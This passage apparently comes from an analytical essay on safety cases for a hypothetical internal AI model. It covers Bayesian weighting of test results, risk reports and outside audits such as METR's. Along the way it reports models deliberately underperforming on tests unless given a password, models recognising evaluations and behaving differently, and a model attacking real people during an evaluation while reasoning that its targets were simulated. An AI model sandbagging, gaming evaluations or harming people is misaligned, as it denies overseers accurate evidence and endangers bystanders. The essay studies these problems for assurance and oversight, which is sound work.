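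Viger's point about invented doubts holds only while people also look for doubts themselves, as Viger recommends. If the company relied on the model's list alone, any doubt missing from it would create false confidence. Using M to list doubts about itself would be worse, because a model that would hide a flaw from a code reviewer might also leave that flaw off the list.

### Counter-cases and risk cases

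In an eliminative case, the same person writes the doubts and hopes to refute them. A developer can instead ask someone else to argue against the claim.

A *counter-case* is an argument for the opposite of the top claim. How much it has to prove depends on how the developer worded that claim. Google DeepMind claimed that its model "could not" cause severe harm, so each of the three counter-cases from its external reviewers only had to show that the model could. M's top claim is that three months of use *will not* cause severe harm, so a counter-case would have to show that it will.

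A *risk case* is an argument that the system is dangerous. It can succeed without showing that harm will happen. Suppose a team showed that M had a 1 in 20 chance of causing severe harm. The counter-case would fail, because M would probably cause no severe harm, but the risk case would be more than strong enough to stop the deployment. A critic of a claim worded like M's should therefore write a risk case.

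The *International AI Safety Report* has since cited Clymer and colleagues' recommendation that evaluators review a risk case beside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, but they also say that the inventors wanted risk cases to replace safety cases. If the authorities were deciding whether to replace safety cases, their rejection doesn't settle whether evaluators should read both.

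A better reason for caution is that evaluators would have to choose between two long documents, and might favour the side with more staff and better access to the model. M's developer could reduce this problem by giving an outside team the same access as its own staff. It could then add each danger the team describes to the safety case as a defeater, so that evaluators would have a single argument to judge.

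## How strongly test results support a claim about a model

An author who starts from the evidence knows that M failed all 40 access-control tasks and has to work out how strong a claim this result supports. The company wants to conclude that M cannot get past the access controls. How well the result supports that conclusion depends largely on how often a model that *could* get past the controls would still fail all 40 tasks.

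### From the measured claim to the useful claim

The measured claim is that M failed all 40 tasks on a copy of the controls, and the *useful claim* is that M cannot get past the real controls. Inferring the second from the first requires showing that the copy matches the network, that the tasks are no harder than a real attempt, and that the testers drew out M's full ability.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a problem from the Second World War to show what can happen without this argument. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But all the measurements came from planes that had survived, so they were evidence that a plane can survive heavy damage to the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald inferred that planes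 with heavy damage to the engine had not come back, and advised putting armour where there were no holes.

A claim with several parts needs support for each part. Learning that a card is an ace makes it more likely to be the ace of hearts, but no more likely to be red. Similarly, M's failures to get past the controls raise the probability of "M cannot get past the controls and would not misuse its permissions", but they don't support the claim that M would not misuse its permissions.

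### Three measures of support

Let C be the useful claim and E the evidence. P(C | E), the probability of C given E, can be high simply because C was probable to begin with. A *confirmation measure* shows how much difference the evidence made. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, describe several, including these:

Keynes = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

Good = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

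Kemeny–Oppenheim = [P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

Keynes's measure, from 1921, compares confidence in the claim before and after seeing the evidence. Good's comes from wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, and Kemeny and Oppenheim published theirs in 1952. Both compare how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. All three measures are positive when the evidence supports the claim and zero when it makes no difference.

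A test result that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false is not evidence for or against it. For example, if a faulty grading script recorded a failure whatever M did, P(E | C) and P(E | not C) would both be 1, and Good's measure would be log 1, or zero. To estimate P(E | not C), the assessor also has to imagine that the claim is false, much as they would when writing a defeater.

The measures can rank evidence differently. Suppose one test raises the probability of a claim from 0.5 to 0.9 and another raises it from 0.9 to 0.99. Keynes's measure is higher for the first test, because the probability nearly doubled, while Good's is higher for the second, because the odds rose elevenfold instead of ninefold. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the measures to agree when evidence is strong, but Keynes's can only be small when a claim is already probable, so Good's seems more informative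 for a safety case.

Strong support for a claim doesn't guarantee that the claim is probable. Suppose a medical test detects every case of a disease that 1% of people have, but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. A positive result is ten times as likely in someone with the disease as in someone without it, yet a person who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having the disease. An assessor therefore needs the claim's prior probability as well as the measure of support.

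### The arithmetic for M

Suppose the company's experts put the probability that M lacks the ability at 0.70 before testing. They think a model without the ability would fail the test with probability 0.98, which leaves a little room for luck and grading errors. A model with the ability would fail with probability 0.10. These figures are invented, but the method works for any others. After M fails:

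odds before the test = 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33

ratio = 0.98 / 0.10 = 9.8

odds after the test = 2.33 × 9.8 = 22.9

probability that M lacks the ability = 22.9 / 23.9 ≈ 0.96

Now suppose half of all able models would fail every task, because the testers' prompts were weak or the models underperformed deliberately. The other half still fail with probability 0.10, so the overall probability that an able model fails becomes 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.10) = 0.55.

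| | Able models seldom fail | Half of able models fail regardless |
|---|---|---|
| P(fail if able) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Ratio | 9.8 | 1.8 |
| Probability that M lacks the ability | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Probability that M has it | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Keynes (base 10) | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Good (base 10) | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Kemeny–Oppenheim | 0.81 | 0.28 |

Both columns have the same test report, but the probability that M has the dangerous ability is more than four times as high in the second.

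Repeating the test would hardly help. If the same half of able models fail every time, the ratio can never exceed 2, and the probability that M lacks the ability can never exceed 0.82. Bloomfield and Rushby derive a more general rule for a second item of evidence, E₂, that follows a first, E₁:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

A second piece of evidence adds the most support for a claim when it would be unlikely given the first piece alone, but likely if the claim were also true. Suppose the claim is that model M cannot do a task, and M has already failed it 40 times. Another failure adds little because it is already expected. It would be more informative if M still failed after the testers had trained it on a correct solution.

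### Models that fail on purpose

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. One team trained five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had been given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly identifying all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, which was still worse than chance.

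Training was much better at removing underperformance than at identifying it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored every sandbagging model to full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a jump in scores didn't prove that a model had been holding back. This ambiguity matters less for M's safety case, because the company mainly needs to know what M can do. If such training reduced the share of able models that fail regardless from one half to one in twenty, P(fail if able) would fall to 0.145. A failed test would then raise the probability that M lacks the ability to about 0.94.

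This result may not carry over to M. A password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms without having been deliberately trained to, and demonstrations from *other* tasks didn't work. The tests also had clear right answers, which many dangerous tasks lack. Still, the company could use a similar experiment to replace its guess of "half" with a measurement. It could build models known to have the ability, train them to hide it, and count how many of them its tests miss. Taylor and colleagues used only ten models, too few to estimate that miss rate.

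### Models that recognise a test

To behave well only during tests, a model must be able to tell them from ordinary use. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 746 records of tests and real use and asked them which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each family of closed models scored highest.

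Models also consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested. In UK AISI's tests for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The same figure appears in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

This doesn't show that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring an effect. A judge model connected internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema,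 2026) points out that Anthropic hardly estimated the effect's size or even its direction.

Evidence is mixed on whether suspecting a test makes a model behave more safely. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But the researchers saw no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes, and suspicion may be more common in scenarios that are easier to handle safely. An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research is better evidence of cause and effect. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased its covert behaviour, and adding reasoning about tests reduced it.

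A dispute over AISI's tests shows how this weakens evidence. AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test. If good test behaviour is about equally likely under either explanation, more of it won't show which one is right.

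Vishwarupe and colleagues define the *evaluation differential* as the rate of some behaviour in test-like settings minus its rate in settings like real use. They prove that this difference cannot be calculated from an average score. Suppose one model behaves well in every test and never in real use, and another behaves well half the time in both. Both average 50% over equal numbers of test and real-use settings, but the differential is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. To tell them apart, a tester has to compare the two settings directly.

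Bad behaviour in a test deserves more weight than good behaviour. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unrelated to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. If M used the password left in a file, the company shouldn't dismiss the result just because M suspected a test.

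### The black-box argument

The company tests M as a *black box*. The testers see its inputs and outputs, but not how it gets from one to the other. There is a general argument that such tests cannot support high-criticality claims, meaning claims that a very serious failure is extremely unlikely.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the arithmetic for airliners, where a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion hours. If all we know about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is about 50%. Testing an aircraft's software to the required level would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, it would still take over a century.

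Regulators can certify airliners because engineers know more about the software than its test results. If they are already 95% confident that it has no critical faults, *n* hours without failure make it likely that another 10*n* will pass without a critical failure. At first, they also need assurance only for the first few months and the first few aircraft, and they can use the experience from those flights to support later claims. With both advantages, 10,000 hours of testing might be enough. But the initial confidence has to come from a near-complete understanding of how the system works.

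Bloomfield and Rushby make this case about conventional systems. Applied to M, the argument has three premises:

1. Tests alone cannot show that severe harm is extremely unlikely.
2. The missing confidence has to come from understanding how the system works.
3. Nobody understands M well enough to supply it.

The first premise is hard to dispute. A developer can accumulate test hours more easily than an aircraft maker, because it can run many more copies of a model than the aircraft maker can of a flight computer. But the calculation also requires the tests to be a fair sample of real use, and they aren't if the model behaves differently in tests, no matter how many hours it runs. The replies therefore concern the other two premises or the size of the claim.

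**Evidence about training.** A developer can justify some prior confidence without knowing how a model works inside. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely, partly from experience with earlier models and partly from how the company trained the current ones. If similar evidence raised the prior for M's inability from 0.70 to 0.95, a failed test with the weak ratio of 1.8 would bring it to 0.97. Nearly all of that confidence would come from the prior, so a reviewer should examine the evidence about training more closely than the test. Each of the report's supporting claims uses one line of evidence, such as experience with earlier models, to conclude that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", which is a much weaker claim than a probability of one in a billion. Anthropic also acknowledges that abilities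 may change suddenly with scale, in which case earlier models would be a poor guide.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, could make M less of a black box, but it doesn't yet provide the understanding that the argument demands. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain networks fully and towards safety uses that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, December 2025) describes a similar, earlier move by Google DeepMind's team.

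Partial access can still improve the evidence about M. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic translated internal activity into text and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. A company with such a tool could check for the same signs in M's internal activity during the 40 tasks. Lindsey describes growing concern that outputs and written reasoning will reveal less, because Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Evaluation matters because the probes in the sandbagging game detected a real sandbagger but also raised false alarms.

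The company can also make a weaker claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims by how well they hold up when a model behaves differently in tests and in real use. A claim that a model *can* do something under test conditions still holds. A claim about *how often* it does something becomes less certain, and a claim that the rate is below a safe limit may be false. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases and the limit is 10%. If other evidence suggests that tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the estimated rate in real use is 25%, which is over the limit.

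The test results still support the claim that M failed these 40 tasks after training on a correct solution. That claim is too weak to establish the top claim alone, but it can be useful alongside controls that would limit the damage if M were more capable than it seemed. The three-month limit resembles the aviation practice of starting with a short period and a few aircraft, but it offers less protection here because a model that would misbehave only given a better opportunity would also produce three months of clean logs.

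The black-box argument therefore seems right about tests on their own, and it is a strong objection to any safety case that relies on test results to show that the probability of severe harm is tiny. Tests can still help support a modest claim about M's abilities in a restricted setting.

### Evidence that answers the wrong question

Even strong evidence may not help with the decision. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, teams of experts worked with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model was below the company's higher risk threshold, but asked what kind of higher number would have crossed it. Without an answer, readers can tell that the model has improved but not how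 close it is to the threshold.

An author working upward from the evidence can easily end up in this position, because the tests come first. M's developer could measure M's success rate on access-control tasks precisely and still not know whether to let M delete backups. One remedy is to write down, before running the test, how each possible result would affect the deployment.

The evidence may also be *selected*, like the planes that returned. Suppose the company ran five different tests of the same ability and showed reviewers only one that M had failed. If an able model fails each test independently with probability 0.10, the chance that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. A model without the ability would almost certainly fail at least one. The likelihood ratio is then about 2.4 instead of 9.8, and the probability that M lacks the ability rises from the prior of 0.70 to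 only 0.85. A reviewer who didn't know about the other four tests would calculate 0.96.

A developer can select evidence without being dishonest, because it decides which tests to pay for and who may run them. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released the model without submitting it to the institute, which it had never bypassed before. Outside review helps only as far as the reviewers' access allows. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluator METR. They relied on Anthropic's report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions during the company's check. But reviewers who see only a developer's report can't find a test that the developer left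 out. M's developer could give them a complete register of the tests it planned, ran and abandoned, including those that M passed.

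## Risk reports and overall judgement in place of a full structured case

Evidence too weak to support a full safety case can still inform a decision. A developer could publish what it knows about a model's dangers, give its overall judgement of the risk and let other experts disagree. Ryan Greenblatt thinks this is a more realistic aim than a full safety case for the most dangerous systems, and Anthropic's policy has moved towards this approach.

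### Greenblatt's argument

Greenblatt considers *high-assurance* safety cases, which are arguments that outsiders can audit and that show the existential risk from a company's AI to be very low. His working figure is a total risk below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. If companies build and use AI within four years that outperforms top human experts at virtually all work that people can do remotely, he puts the chance that they succeed in making such cases below 20%. He wrote this when Anthropic's October 2024 policy was the latest, so nearly half of the four years have passed.

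His argument has five main premises:

1. Writing an auditable case is much harder than gathering enough evidence to persuade an expert who studies all of it. The written case must also be thorough and free of important errors.
2. The company would need security that could withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and no company is likely to have it in time.
3. Known methods probably can't rule out scheming with enough confidence.
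4. Companies won't pause until they can make the case, because the pause would probably last many years and they would stop being competitive.
5. Asking researchers to argue that a model is safe is bad for their thinking.

He concludes that researchers should concentrate on gathering and publishing evidence about risk, including evidence of danger.

Greenblatt illustrates the third premise with some arithmetic. Suppose the evidence turns out unusually well and lowers the probability of scheming to 3%, an outcome he considers about 15% likely. To get from there to 0.25%, the company would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 13 to 1:

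odds of scheming = 0.03 / 0.97 = 0.031

odds after further evidence = 0.031 / 13 = 0.0024, or a probability of about 0.24%

The further evidence might be a control argument that existing measures would stop the model even if it schemed. Greenblatt sees perhaps a 40% chance that control can't achieve a tenfold reduction without an unacceptable burden, and a 25% chance that it can't achieve even a fourfold one. By the same arithmetic, a tenfold reduction would leave 0.31% and a fourfold one 0.77%, both above the limit even after the unusually good evidence.

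The limit makes a large difference. At 1%, fourfold control would be enough, and at 5%, the good evidence about scheming would be enough without any control. Greenblatt agrees that a case for 5% is more viable, but thinks it would probably still need the security that companies lack.

Earlier AI systems might do some of the missing safety work. Greenblatt estimates that, on optimistic assumptions, they could add six years' worth of research before the most capable system arrives. But five of those years would come from systems that speed up research tenfold, and the company would first need a safety case showing that those systems weren't sabotaging the research.

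The fourth premise is partly a recommendation. Greenblatt wouldn't want a relatively responsible company to pause alone, because it could use its own systems to reduce the risk from its competitors. He doubts companies would stop even if they believed they were imposing a 5% existential risk each year, though some might if they put the risk above 50%. He therefore worries about tests that could go into a safety case if the model passed but wouldn't change anyone's decision if it failed.

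The second, third and fourth premises are objections to demanding very low risk, but a structured argument can have a weaker conclusion. M's developer could draw a tree of claims under the conclusion "the chance of severe harm is below 5%" and list the weakest steps. Only the first and fifth premises count against doing this, and the first is less persuasive when the conclusion is modest.

### Whether writing a case distorts thinking

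Feakins and colleagues reply that the fifth premise applies to cases written once a team already has a finished model to defend. They think a proper case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. Recording a danger early does make it harder to explain away later, but a team that starts early still hopes to deploy the model. The reply also does not address Greenblatt's premises about security and scheming.

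Joshua Clymer, first author of *Safety Cases*, expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking, whereas Greenblatt predicts the opposite. Thinking about them made Clymer notice failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen in use. For instance, one copy of a model might turn against people and then send all the other copies the argument that persuaded it. Clymer thinks developers may have to run a mixture of models that don't share the same faults. This is one researcher's experience, but Greenblatt's claim about harm to honest thinking is also an impression rather than a finding.

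Clymer gave this view by email to someone asking researchers whether safety cases deserve priority. Although safety cases help with thinking, Clymer prefers risk reports for now because safety cases take more work and would restrict development more, which makes them harder to get through politically. Clymer thinks companies could already write comprehensive safety cases, but that publishing them is more work than it is worth. An anonymous researcher answered that developers want to deploy potentially unsafe systems and should therefore have to argue that those systems are safe enough. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, has complained more broadly that the field focuses too much on scenarios with enough political will for costly safety measures. The person who collected these views concluded that technical researchers should favour work that would be valuable even if nobody ever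 required safety cases.

The main argument for a structured case is that outsiders can't check a judgement without knowing the steps behind it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Cotra also says that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims that others could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A safety case diagram would show the steps, but reviewers would still lack an agreed way to test some of the claims it rests on.

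### From affirmative cases to Risk Reports

The main real-world example of this choice is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that each model was far enough from a set of capability thresholds, or upgrade its safeguards.

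The AI R&D-4 threshold required a different affirmative case, close to a safety case for misalignment. Once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had mitigated them.

The company practised before any model reached the threshold. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models the company had deployed as of summer 2025. It concluded that the risk of autonomous actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the work differed from earlier exercises about hypothetical models because the team had to find out exactly what security and interpretability evidence the company had. This changed the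 focus of the work considerably.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but added that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. This was a sensible way to handle an ambiguous threshold, because the company could examine the danger without first deciding whether the model had crossed it.

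Two weeks later the company replaced the whole framework with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), apparently before the affirmative case on misalignment was due. It has since revised the policy four times, and on 2 December 2026 it still listed version 3.4, effective from July, as current.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Central promise | No training or deployment of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Regular publication of the risks, and of why the benefits justify them |
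| Main argument | Affirmative cases tied to capability thresholds | An assessment of each threat and of overall risk |
| Timing | After a fourfold rise in effective computation or six months of other improvements | Every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models |
| Standard of safety | Risk below acceptable levels, whatever competitors do | A strong argument for safety, recommended to the whole industry |

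Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives as its main reason that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened. It also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid, and says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a future model has crossed a threshold.

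The company still promises to make the stronger argument under some conditions. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development as needed. It also promises to match its competitors if all of them can make such arguments. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances. These conditions support Greenblatt's fourth premise, since even a developer that favours strong arguments won't commit to waiting for one unconditionally.

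*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the change with reservations. Risk Reports increase transparency, though they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company wouldn't follow, but worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This seems fair, but a commitment that a company expects to break at least lets outsiders see when it does, and the new policy gives them fewer chances to find a breach.

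### What a Risk Report must contain

Under version 3.4 of the policy, a Risk Report covers the threats that Anthropic considered and its criteria for choosing them, the evidence about each model, and the mitigations in place. For every threat, the company must estimate the risk that remains after mitigation. It must then assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. The policy also requires Anthropic to review missed safety goals, changes in safeguards, and decisions to use models internally between reports.

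The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, give final approval to the report. If the company thinks industry-wide risk is high and defends its own models partly by arguing that others are just as dangerous, it must compare itself with its competitors. When that comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, must also approve the report.

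A safety case for M would have to be ready before M's three months began. By contrast, because M is for internal use, a Risk Report would have to cover it only if the company had determined that M's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceeded those of models it had already analysed. In that case, the company would also have to produce a separate analysis within 30 days of the determination. If M were no riskier than its predecessors, the three months could pass without any published analysis of it.

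Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and its second in August. Between the two, it assessed Claude Mythos Preview and judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It added that it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the second report is 186 pages long and raises its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also discloses a gap in the company's automatic filters for chemical and biological misuse that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

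The August report is more structured than its name suggests. Its section on misalignment has eight numbered claims, two of them with numbered subclaims. One claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is a side claim about completeness. Anthropic also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. The sections on automated research and on weapons are less formal.

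But no rule connects the list of limitations to the claims. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that the company several times concedes a version of an objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged. Under Assurance 2.0, a conceded doubt would block the claim above it until somebody dealt with it, whereas readers of a prose report have to notice for themselves that a doubt was left unresolved.

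### What METR found

Outside reviews give some evidence of how well these documents work. The evaluator METR has reviewed several, beginning with the pilot. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's argument that its conclusion also applied to future models within a stated scope. METR read the unredacted version and agreed with the assessment of the risk. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report (2026) drew on non-public material from Anthropic and on METR's own measurements of the model.

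The most revealing review concerns automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. Most of its tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems:

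- The lowest answer that staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 1%.
- Five people initially gave a higher answer. The company followed up with them but not with those whose answers were reassuring.
- The survey's title and wording may have encouraged staff to understate what the model could do.
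- The argument considered only *full* automation. AI could also speed up progress dangerously if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR also found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The report stated that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one had never directly answered the question.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely for reasons outside the report. Its own evaluations supported this conclusion, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone.

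This fits Greenblatt's first premise well, because experts with enough evidence accepted a conclusion that the written argument didn't establish. It also supports requiring better documents. Some of the persuasive evidence existed only because the model had already been in use for months, so that evidence couldn't have supported the decision to release the model. If a model could do irreversible damage in its first week, such evidence would come too late.

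The August report led to a different disagreement. The threshold for automated research is now partly about speed, and the company meets it if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress and further acceleration looks likely. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2, more likely too high than too low, but treated a true figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

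"Less than 2" was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the threshold was some way off. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed it.

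On 10 November, five days after METR's review, the company told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner explains that it based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The public can't assess those forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. The company said it redacted the information because it could speed up other developers.

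### When outsiders have to look

Version 3.4 requires outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one that the company judges to have crossed the threshold for automated research. A report counts as significantly redacted if someone with only the public version couldn't meaningfully decide whether to agree with it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report.

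The November announcement makes the first condition hard to apply. The policy defines "highly capable" for individual models, but the company announced that it had met the threshold through a trend. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. But the company plans to have Risk Reports externally reviewed once it has met the threshold, so the next report should have an external reviewer under either reading.

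Reviewers under the policy must have relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company and some incentive to be candid. They receive the report with only legally required redactions, and the company asks for public comments within 30 days. Earlier reviews had weaker terms, since Anthropic could veto publication of METR's May review and of the later one by Jurkovic and colleagues. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

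Other developers will need outside reviewers too. According to Anthropic, the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

### What an auditor could test

Suppose the company hires an auditor for M. It could provide a full safety case or a prose report concluding that the risk is low.

| What the auditor wants to know | Structured case | Prose report |
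|---|---|---|
| Is the evidence accurate? | Inspect the test records | Inspect the test records |
| Does the conclusion follow? | Test each step and its side claim | Work out what the steps are, then test them |
| Is the list of dangers complete? | Challenge the written side claim | Look for omissions |
| What if one fact turns out to be wrong? | Trace which claims depended on it | Ask the authors to judge again |
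| Is the risk acceptable? | Compare it with the definition in the top claim | Find out what "low" means |

Structuring the argument makes little difference to the accuracy of the evidence. METR discovered the miscounted answer because Anthropic gave it details of the survey. If Anthropic had instead drawn a GSN diagram with "no participant thought the model met the threshold" at the bottom, an auditor without those details would have missed the error. So an auditor who could have only one would do better to ask for access to the records than for a diagram.

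The mistake about full automation is different, because a structured case could have exposed it without any confidential data. To get from "the model can't fully automate research" to "the risk is very low", the author would have had to state a side claim that nothing short of full automation is dangerous, and a reviewer could have questioned it. METR had to reconstruct the argument first. The report didn't single out its main claims, so METR selected them itself and then rated its agreement with each claim and the quality of the reasoning and information behind it.

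Procedures are the easiest thing for auditors to test. They can check whether a report appeared on time, whether it disclosed every redaction, and whether at least 200 employees received the unredacted report, as version 3.4 requires. Anthropic plans to commission a third-party review about once a year that will cover its procedures but not substantive outcomes. A company could pass such a review while badly misjudging the risk. Without a technical standard to work from, auditors may check little besides procedures.

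An outside organisation can also write the risk assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot that covers misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Companies are easier to compare when one author assesses them all, and that author, rather than the developer, chooses which claims to make. But developers still control what the author can access, and readers still have to trust expert judgement if the evidence is secret.

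For M, the company could both publish evidence and structure an argument. It could write a risk report of moderate length, number the claims that the decision depends on, and add a side claim to each step. The auditor would see all the test records and publish a verdict on every numbered claim, including those whose evidence the company had redacted. This would cost much less than a high-assurance case. If the auditor then rejected the claim that M cannot get past the access controls, the company would know which part of its plan to change.

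## Putting a number on confidence in the whole argument

An executive deciding whether to deploy M may want a single figure for how likely the top claim is to be true. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate this figure from assessors' confidence in the claims below the top one. The simplest is to add up the assessors' doubts about those claims.

### The sum of doubts

Write conf(C) for an assessor's probability that a claim C is true, and doubt(C) for 1 − conf(C). Suppose the claims C₁ to Cₙ, including the side claim, together imply a parent claim P. Then P can be false only if at least one of them is false, and the probability of that is no more than the sum of their separate doubts:

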